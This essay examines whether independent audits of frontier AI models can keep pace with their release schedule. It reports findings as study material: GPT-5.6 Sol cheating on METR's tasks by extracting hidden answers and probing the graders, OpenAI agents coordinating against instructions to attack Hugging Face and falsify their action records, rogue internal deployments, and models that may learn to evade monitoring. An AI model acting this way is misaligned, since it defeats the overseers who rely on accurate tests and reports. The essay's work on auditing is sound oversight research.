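| What METR examined | Counting from | Published | Days | Newer Opus or Fable models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Release, 5 February | 12 March | 35 | None |
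| Anthropic's February case that its models could not dangerously automate research | Release of Opus 4.6, 5 February | 8 May | 92 | Opus 4.7 |
| The same case as Anthropic made it in August | The date of the models assessed, 15 July | 5 November | 113 | Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 |
| How far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | Start of work, 12 August | 5 November | 85 | Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 |
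| Opus 5.5 | Release, 22 September | 22 September | 0 | None |

Opus 4.6 was the newest Opus for 70 days, and the sabotage review was available for half of that time. The review of the research case came out 22 days after Opus 4.7 had replaced Opus 4.6, so it was available for none of it. That review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

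METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This conclusion would have been more useful earlier, but the public learned of it 16 weeks after the date in question.

These intervals probably overstate the working time, because in three of the five cases METR was reviewing a written argument by Anthropic and could not start until Anthropic had written it. The document under review can also change during the review. Anthropic revised its sabotage report on 3 March, and METR (2026) published a review of each edition.

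The longest piece of continuous work was the assessment of Anthropic's research speed, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. It did not assess the safety of a model, but it shows what a deep examination involves. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test scores, computing and staffing data, and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

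METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes two difficulties besides time: much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR changed its mind several times during the work about what might slow further progress. METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9 times the earlier rate, compared with the 1.7 Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5, because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

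The report on Opus 5.5 appeared on release day, which shows that early access can eliminate the public wait for some kinds of audit. It also helps if the auditor gets the version that will be released. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas AISI's sabotage study used a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5 and left open how closely the released model matched it. But some claims can't be checked even with the final version. In its report on Sol, METR (2026) warned that training might be teaching models to evade the developer's monitoring, and said that a traditional pre-release test can't check this because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

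The audit time a therefore depends heavily on the claim being checked. An auditor can measure a model's ability in time for the release if she has tests ready and gets the model early, but examining whether a company would notice its models misbehaving has taken months. The fourth premise is much stronger for claims about whether a company would notice misbehavior than for claims about what a model can do.

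METR gives few models either kind of examination. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists four METR model evaluation reports between August 2025 and September 2026, one of them on a Claude model. Anthropic released at least 12 models in that period. METR evaluated so few models partly by choice, since METR (2025) had decided to assess each company periodically as a whole instead of concentrating on single models.

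A government institute can examine more systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 systems in two years, or about one every three and a half weeks, though this rate doesn't measure how long each one takes. Audits that assess how strong a model's safeguards are will probably take longer as those safeguards improve. According to the same report, AISI's experts broke the safeguards of every system they tested, but for certain kinds of harmful request, one model took 40 times as much effort as another released six months earlier.

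### Models in use before release

Companies often use a new model internally before they sell it, so an audit timed to the release may miss the first months of its use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the dates when three Anthropic models that METR learned about finished training. The first finished in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. None had been released when METR published its report on 5 November, at least 97 days after the first finished training.

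Staff were already using such models. In informal polls, employees estimated that the most capable one made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence of real productivity, but the polls do show that employees were using the model.

To include internal use, let a company use a version for u weeks before releasing it. If the audit starts at release, the share of the version's whole life that it covers falls to:

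coverage = (T − a) / (u + T)

Suppose a model is used internally for 14 weeks before release and its successor comes out 11 weeks after release. If a five-week audit starts at release, coverage is 6 of 25 weeks, or 24%. Excluding internal use, it is 6 of 11 weeks, or 55%. An auditor might care less about the internal weeks because fewer people are using the model, or more because those people may let it work on the company's own systems.

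METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a study covering February and March 2026. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). METR published the study on 19 May, seven weeks after the period it covered (*Featured Research*). A company finishing internal models at roughly the rate Anthropic finished its three would have had at least one new model by then.

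### Tests that wear out

An auditor who already has suitable tests can start on the day she receives a model. But tests become too easy as models improve, and she may have to build new ones before she can measure anything. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score too high for the test to separate them. In February 2026, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, and its case that Opus 4.6 could not automate research rested largely on a survey of 16 employees.

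METR's main test reached its ceiling the same year. It gives a model over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. If a model completes 95% of one-hour tasks, 70% of four-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is between four and 16 hours, and a curve fitted to the results gives a usable estimate. But if a later model completes 80% of the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than any task in the test, and the estimate depends on extending the curve beyond the data.

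The result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 also depended on how METR scored cheating. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it hid programs in its intermediate submissions to learn how METR would test its work. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
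|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten 20-hour tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if the auditor counts cheating as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if she excludes those attempts, and 70% if she counts them as successes. The first method puts the horizon below 20 hours, and the other two put it above. With Sol, excluding the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

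Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the standard method placed Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6. The highest estimate amounts to nearly seven working weeks. METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it is of a weaker kind, since some of it came from the company under examination and the rest assumes that Sol follows the trend.

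Checking for cheating also lengthens an audit. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a measurement of ability, to make sure that cheating has not inflated the result. It says this slows its work, and it worries that faster releases will pressure evaluators to skip the checks that a reliable result needs.

### Small revisions, reused work and pauses

Many versions don't need the complete audit that the formula assumes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 relies partly on the assessment of Fable 5, a model released 45 days earlier. Anthropic had judged Fable 5's alignment risk very low, and it found Opus 5 no more capable overall and saw no new worrying tendencies. Outside evaluators also rely on earlier assessments. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement on models like GPT-5, which it had already examined, after finding no changes to the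 architecture, training incentives or means of action that mattered for the risks it was considering.

If versions arrive every five weeks and only every third one needs a full audit, the full audits are due 15 weeks apart. An 11-week audit then finishes with four weeks left, so its results are available for 27% of the interval instead of none of it. But someone has to establish that the versions in between are small revisions. A version number is poor evidence of that, since the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users didn't get a new name. For Opus 5, Anthropic made the comparison itself, and any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 could carry over.

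Auditors also save time by reusing task sets, grading programs and probes, and AI systems can do a growing share of the routine work. This is probably the main reason a report can be ready on release day. It helps least when the tests have become too easy for the models or when checking a claim requires access that the auditor has to negotiate again.

Several laboratories paused or delayed work during 2026, which might have given auditors time to catch up. If a developer holds back the next version for two weeks, T rises from five weeks to seven, and the coverage of a three-week audit rises from 40% to 57%. This gain applies to only one version unless the developer keeps to the slower schedule. Delaying a version's release helps auditors examine that version only if they have access to it during the delay. A pause in training may not delay a release if the company already has finished models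 waiting.

So far there is little sign of a lasting slowdown. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Amodei called for the industry to slow down while METR was still examining his company. METR then estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks. This estimate is uncertain, and Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the analysis, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

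A company that improves its models twice as fast could release updates of the same size twice as often, which would halve T. It could instead keep its schedule and change more in each version. Auditors would then have the same number of weeks but could reuse less of their earlier work.

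## Using AI systems to audit AI systems

AI that speeds up development could also speed up auditing. If an auditor can give most of her work to a model, the audit time in the coverage formula might fall from weeks to hours, and each better model would also be a better audit assistant. This is the main technical reply to the premise that new model versions arrive faster than auditors can gather evidence about them.

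### An automated audit, step by step

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses AI models to audit other AI models. An auditor model tests a target model, and a judge model scores the result. A researcher could use Petri to test, for example, whether a target would report its employer's wrongdoing to outsiders without permission.

1. She writes a seed instruction describing the scenario. For example, the target works at an invented company and has to summarise documents, some of which reveal wrongdoing.
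2. The auditor model plans the test, writes the target's instructions, and makes up the tools and documents.
3. It then talks to the target, playing the user and inventing the result of every tool the target calls. If one approach leads nowhere, it can rewind the conversation and try another.
4. The judge model scores the transcript on qualities such as deception and flattery.
5. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revises her seed.

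Petri runs many seeds in parallel. Anthropic first demonstrated it on 14 models with 111 seeds, and says a researcher can test a new hypothesis with minutes of hands-on work. Because each test takes so little work, researchers can also easily vary a scenario. Some target models tried to report the company even when its supposed wrongdoing was putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that these models may be following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm, a possibility that a single conversation would not have revealed.

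Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI used it for its sabotage tests. An add-on to the third version runs tests with the instructions and software that the target model has in real use, so that the target is less likely to recognise a test. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to keep it independent of any AI company. But Petri's users still have to choose an auditor model and a judge, and many of the best candidates come from the companies whose models need auditing.

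Petri is designed to discover behaviours, not to measure how common they are. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that does measure this. The researcher specifies one behaviour, a model writes many scenarios that might bring it out, and the tool calculates the share of conversations that a judge scores at least 7 out of 10 for that behaviour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues produced tests of four behaviours and ran them on 16 models in only a few days.

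### How accurate automated auditors are

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom by instructing copies of Claude to show ten different quirks and comparing each with an ordinary copy. Bloom clearly distinguished nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. This was a fairly easy test, because nobody had trained the copies to hide anything.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models in *AuditBench* not to confess, which made them harder to audit. One of the auditing agent's tools was a set of transcripts from Petri. The agent noticed that a model deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts with this tool, compared with 17 using ordinary conversation alone. However, its success on another behaviour, concerning animal welfare, fell from 60 to 37. Good evidence didn't always help, because the agent sometimes neglected a tool, mistook noise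 for a signal, or failed to form a hypothesis from what it saw.

AI judges can agree with people fairly well. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges put the transcripts in the same order, was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These two models had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying the two models' mistakes. Agreement was best for very low and very high scores.

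The results also depend on the auditor model. For the quirk "increasing pep", the average scores of the quirky and ordinary models differed by only about one point out of ten when GPT-5 was the auditor, compared with about six points with other auditors. Someone who switched auditors between two versions of a target could easily mistake the smaller gap for an improvement in the target.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured false alarms by having five models look for misconduct that METR's human reviewers had labelled in transcripts of AI agents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of transcripts without misconduct, the best models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on how a task is scored, and about 80% of cases of sandbagging. The sandbagging was mostly artificial, since researchers had told the agents to sabotage their tasks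 and then edited those instructions out of the reasoning.

A 5% false alarm rate is a serious problem if misconduct is rare. Suppose an auditor has 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain sabotage. At these rates, the model catches 80 of the 100 but also flags 4,995 transcripts that contain none, so only about one in 63 flagged transcripts contains sabotage. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more sabotage.

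Hall and Thompson conclude that current models can't be relied on to catch nearly every case of misconduct, but are very useful for estimating how common it is. These estimates work best when misconduct is common. In the example, the auditor could take the 5.075% of transcripts flagged, subtract the 5% false alarm rate, and divide by the 75-point gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate to get the correct answer, 0.1%. But if she believed the false alarm rate was 4.9%, she would get 0.23%, more than twice the true figure. If 10% of transcripts contained sabotage, the same mistake would only raise her estimate from 10% to 10.1%.

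### Automated researchers that repair faults

After an audit finds a fault, someone has to repair the model and audit it again. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested how well agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 could do the repairs. The study used small open models and ten faults that public tests can measure, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the model's score and tried again.

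For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers gave 28 people with AI safety research experience up to eight hours to suggest ideas for seven of the faults, and carried out 30 of those ideas. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%.

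Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea once while the agents could revise theirs after each result. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the model and avoided a significant loss of general ability. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and choosing the highest score favours methods that got lucky. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer would look about 5 points better than it was. The cost difference is easier to interpret. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

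The experiment also shows how many parts of an automated process can depend on one company's models. Claude agents devised the repairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in the final Petri tests. Another copy of Opus 4.8 reviewed the agents' work for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), a count that excludes any cheating it failed to recognise. In 26 of the 39, an agent had just rerun the same method to try to get a better score by chance.

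Faster repairs may not help auditors catch up, because each new candidate for release needs its own audit. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to try more than 50 ways of repairing an early version of Opus 4.8. The best reached 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. A company that works this way could have a new candidate every few hours.

### How METR analysed the Hugging Face incident

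In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages during a hacking test, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and how far they trusted their methods. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

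The investigators had six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many several million tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. A person reading 250 words a minute needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Even if each transcript had been only a million tokens long, reading them all would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

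They therefore gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed further agents of their own. This used roughly $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free, though METR took no payment for the work. OpenAI also raised their limit on the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and had to switch off its hacking filters for them because the filters interfered with the analysis.

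The investigators first checked whether they had the whole record. They picked messages at random and had an agent search the transcripts for the moment when each was written. On the second visit, this check suggested that the transcripts OpenAI had selected covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated the share at about 30%. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of which the investigators already had. When the investigators checked again with 100 random messages, the agent found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely author of six more.

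They then ran twelve sweeps, each searching every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or evading security checks. The model picked out relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated passages and some random ones and wrote a report. These reports came to well over a thousand pages. The investigators read what they could, but they had no time to study the results of some sweeps.

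When the investigators could check the agents' work against known answers, some of it was good. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so an agent wrote a program to estimate this from moments when the time appeared on screen. The investigators tested the program by hiding about 139,000 known times and having it estimate them. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the correct time, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test was also easier than the real task, because known times tend to come close together.

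Other work was unreliable. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A sweep for agents that had falsified the record of their own actions found 96 cases but missed several, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues worried that their own impressions were too charitable as a result. They also could not rule out that their assistants were deliberately deceiving them, since about 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They saw no specific case of this,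 but weren't confident they would have noticed one.

They believe a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But they say the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. Even with AI, they published four weeks after their first visit. They spent part of that time obtaining better data and revising the report with OpenAI, delays that faster analysis could not have removed.

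### Shared blind spots

The main objection to automated auditing has three premises:

1. An auditor model often shares data, training methods or a maker with its target, so the two may have the same blind spots.
2. The auditor model is itself opaque, so nobody can tell by inspecting it which faults it will miss.
3. Companies replace auditor models too, so the accuracy of one version may not hold for the next.

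Therefore a clean result from an automated audit is weaker evidence than the auditor's past accuracy suggests.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that errors by AI systems doing safety research are likely to be more correlated than people's, because copies share weights, data and training. It warns that correct pieces of research could still add up to an overconfident judgement that a system is safe. There is little direct evidence about audits. In the tests of Bloom, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed with each other more than any other pair of judges did, but they also agreed most with people, so this doesn't show that they made the same mistakes. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model can fairly audit another from the same company.

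Hall and Thompson did run into the problem of model replacement. Opus 4.8 carried out their labelling task, but the newer Opus 5 and Fable 5 refused. They suspect that different wording would have got the newer models to comply, but changing it would have made the results harder to compare with METR's original ones.

A small calculation shows why shared blind spots matter. Suppose an auditor uses two checkers, each of which misses 10% of faults. Together they miss:

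share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If two AI checkers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, the second misses 10% of the faults that got past the first, so the pair misses 10% × 10% = 1%. If they miss exactly the same faults, the pair still misses 10%. If the second misses half of the faults that got past the first, the pair misses 5%. A third checker with the same 10% miss rate would reduce the figure to 0.1% if all three checkers' errors were independent, but would leave it at 10% if all three missed the same faults.

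The auditor can't tell from each checker's accuracy alone whether the two miss the same faults. She has to give both the same known faults and count how many neither finds. If each misses 100 of 1,000 faults, about 10 shared misses would suggest independence, and 100 would mean that the second checker adds nothing. More checkers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of innocent transcripts and their mistakes are independent, the pair flags almost 10%.

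### Mixed auditors, planted faults and spot checks

Auditing with models from different companies should reduce errors that come from a shared maker, but it may do less about errors that come from similar training data. Facchini found that models from five providers all favoured founders from elite universities, so a mixed panel of judges might not flag the same preference in a target model. Varying the method can also help. In *AuditBench*, ordinary conversation was better at revealing one behaviour and Petri's transcripts were better at revealing another, so an auditor who ran separate audits with each would have a better chance of finding both.

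Planted faults are the best way to keep checking auditor models as new ones replace old ones. Sheshadri and colleagues released their 56 models, so researchers can test each new auditor model on the same faults as the old one without understanding how it works. However, the results apply only to faults like the planted ones, and natural faults may be harder to find. Gupta and colleagues warn that tests lose value when they end up in training data. An auditor model trained on the answers would look more accurate than it is, so researchers would need to keep some planted faults private and make new ones from time to time.

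People can also check a sample of the auditing model's work by hand. The sample should include transcripts that the model cleared, because checking only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but not misses. In the 100,000-transcript example, the model cleared 94,925, of which 20 contained sabotage, or about one in 4,700. Someone who read 300 of the cleared transcripts would probably find no sabotage. Spot checks can therefore show that the model misunderstands a common behaviour, but they are a poor way to find rare faults. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds that training could concentrate an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them.

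People may contribute more by deciding what the model should look for next. Wijk and colleagues' early sweep for deception missed the agents' falsified records. The investigators found some examples while following up the sweep's results on their third visit, then wrote the separate sweep that found the 96 cases.

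## Ways to keep audits current, or to slow the change

Lawmakers, auditors and AI companies have proposed four ways to deal with audits that go out of date. Auditors could repeat their work on a schedule or after every important change. They could examine a company's procedures instead of each model. Companies could let outside evaluators work on their premises all year, or they could train and release new models more slowly.

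### Repeating the audit

Rules for repeating audits are based on the argument's third premise, that evidence about one version may not hold for the next. They cast doubt on the fourth premise by requiring someone to gather new evidence on a fixed date or whenever the model changes. A rule based on changes must also specify how large a change triggers a new audit.

| Rule | What calls for a new review | What the company must then do | Who decides whether a model has changed enough |
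|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A year since the last bias audit | Get a new independent bias audit or stop using the tool | Nobody, since only the date counts |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a report, which for large developers includes a summary of their risk assessment | The developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Publish the same kind of report, and have an independent auditor check compliance every year | The developer |
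| The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models | A new model, a change that undermines the case for accepting its risks, or usually six months for the most capable models | Repeat the risk assessment and update the report to the European Commission | The developer, under the Commission's supervision |

California, New York State and the EU mostly have developers assess their own risks and disclose the results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the Illinois act, which adds independent verification. The governor signed the act in July 2026. Its yearly audit has no counterpart in California or New York law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

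Developers have much control over when a new report is due. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model has changed substantially, but the act sets no minimum for what counts as substantial. The required risk assessments also cover only catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users would probably not have led to a new assessment under such a rule, because OpenAI didn't give the updated model a new name and the harm was of a different kind.

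In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a company's later changes to a model as part of the same model, as long as they build on the same initial large training run. Another company that modifies the model takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third as much computation as the original training. However, the experiments on emergent misalignment showed that the amount of computation used in an update is a poor predictor of its effects.

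Yearly audits are too infrequent for the fastest-changing products. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 were the newest models in their tiers for an average of 71 days. An auditor who examined one of these tiers once a year would have evidence about its newest model for less than 20% of the year, even if she finished the audit in a day. But auditing every model Anthropic released from June to November 2026 would have required an audit every 22 days.

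A trigger also works only if someone notices the change. The cheap monitoring tests that compare a model's answers over time could alert an auditor without relying on the developer to report the change, although they also react to harmless changes. The first Illinois audits aren't due until 2028, so it is too early to say whether they will help. New York City has enforced its yearly audits since 2023, but they cover selection rates, which are fairly easy to test from outside.

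### Agreeing on changes in advance

A regulator can also approve some updates before a company makes them. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) this power for medical devices. A company that wants to sell software for reading scans can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

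Suppose the plan lets a company retrain its software on new scans, provided that tests show with 95% confidence that the software still detects more than 90% of tumours. The company tests each retrained version on 1,000 scans that show a tumour. If the software finds 920 of them, the lower limit on its true detection rate is about 90.6%, so the company can release it. If it finds 910, the limit is about 89.5%, so the company can't release it under the plan.

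A regulator and a company can agree beforehand on what evidence would show that the original finding still holds after the software changes. This works for software that reads medical scans because it has one task, doctors can establish the right answer for each scan, and everyone can agree on what would count as getting worse. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in the original assessment.

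Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model. OpenAI's GPT-4o update would have passed under a plan based on the tests the company ran beforehand, because none of them measured flattery. Developers might still use plans for narrow changes, such as storing the weights with fewer digits or replacing a filter, and for narrow claims about the result. Auditors would then have more time for the updates that nobody could specify in advance.

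### Auditing the company

A company may replace its models every few weeks but keep roughly the same procedures for training, testing and monitoring them. An audit of those procedures could stay accurate for longer than an audit of one model, because its findings don't automatically lapse when a new version arrives. In their January 2026 proposal for frontier auditing, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's safety and security practices as a whole, and to test particular models as part of that work.

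Some risks depend more on the company than on the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples: whether a company's monitors cover every place where it uses a model, and how the company responds when a model behaves worryingly. An auditor can't learn either from the model's weights. Diakopoulos thinks that an audit of a system's governance can reveal things about the model itself, and vice versa.

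The yearly audit in Illinois is mainly of this kind. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, explains any important deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. She can see unredacted documents, though the developer may make her read them on its premises and restrict her notes. The act doesn't require her to test any model.

The main objection is that a company can keep following an approved procedure after the system it was meant for has changed. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach makes this point about companies that buy AI. A firm might adopt a model to summarise documents and gradually start using it to rank them, which can have different legal consequences. Or staff might defer to a tool that was only supposed to support their decisions. Because the approval, documentation and risk register entry all stay in place, nobody reviews the system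 again.

The same thing can happen inside an AI company. An auditor might approve a monitoring procedure for GPT-5.6 Sol, and staff might keep following it after they move to GPT-6 Astra, which writes out less of its reasoning.

Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review", in which the company periodically confirms that a system still has the role and risks it approved. She would also treat provider changes, important updates and new connections to other software as possible reasons to reopen an approval. This is sensible, but the third premise still applies, because someone has to test a monitoring procedure on the current model to find out whether it still works.

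Company audits also need a standard to judge the company by. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, an industry group, objected that the Illinois act would have private auditors make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms were capable of the work. His reply addresses whether there are enough auditors but leaves open what they should count as a pass.

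Developers write part of the standard themselves, in their own frameworks. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that a company could write one set of documents for the law and use another in practice, and points out that Anthropic already has a compliance framework for California's SB 53 that is separate from its own safety policy. Outsiders can still find faults in a company's account of itself. METR did so with Anthropic's February case about automated research, but only after the next Opus model had come out.

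### Who chooses the auditor

The Illinois act lets the developer choose its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. However, a developer that dislikes this year's report could hire a more lenient firm next year.

Some people want the government to license auditors and let them compete. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, proposes that the government set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license "independent verification organisations" to certify developers against them. Developers that chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits. An auditor that failed to ensure the required outcomes could lose its licence. Supporters hope competition would lead auditors to develop better and faster tests, which could weaken the second and fourth premises.

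In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects competition to have the opposite effect, and compares the scheme with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid government-certified agencies to rate packages of loans. If an agency wouldn't give a package the top rating, the bank could go to a competitor. An agency that refused lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened its survival. Scholl adds that regulators fined the accountants of FTX, a collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, just $745,000.

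He also doubts that customers would insist on strict auditors. People who buy a building want strict fire rules because they don't want it to burn down. But a company that buys AI may not be the one harmed by a disaster, so it may be happy with an auditor that keeps the product cheap and gets it out quickly. The government could assign auditors at random to stop developers from shopping around, but that would remove the competition for clients that the scheme relies on to improve auditing methods.

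This last inference seems hasty. Auditors could compete on accuracy instead of for clients if the licensing agency measured accuracy itself. The agency could give each firm models with planted faults and assign more work to the firms that found the most. This test would not show how well firms find natural faults, and it would take the agency a good deal of work. Scholl's objection would still apply to any scheme without such checks.

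### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator who works at the company all year doesn't have to negotiate access for every version, and can start examining a model while it is still in training. Embedding evaluators this way mainly addresses the fourth premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every frontier company give such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. He compares them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

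Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators could also weaken the first premise by examining records of how the company's own staff use a model. Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, wants auditors to observe models without the models detecting it. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, cautions that sampling ordinary use doesn't help to anticipate new problems.

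Chiodo calls Amodei's idea of what auditors need "extremely naive". He says an auditor mainly needs to talk to people, and that giving her a million documents has the same effect as giving her none because she can't use them. But working beside those people could make her less willing to criticise them. Chiodo describes auditors who have a badge and a desk, go to the Friday drinks and come to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

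They also object to the company's right to redact reports. Amodei would let Anthropic remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a proposal that starts by reserving this right has already failed on safety. Edwards expects redactions to be made for political and commercial reasons rather than technical ones.

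Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study of its research speed, which gives some support to this worry, although METR could still publish a higher estimate than Anthropic's own.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* puts the team at six people and describes the terms. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months.

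| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone OpenAI hasn't approved beforehand |
| What they can't see | Customer data, exchanges with lawyers, and usually the models' architecture | Staff messages on Slack, among other things |
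| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| If they disagree | METR can say publicly that the cuts are excessive | Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |

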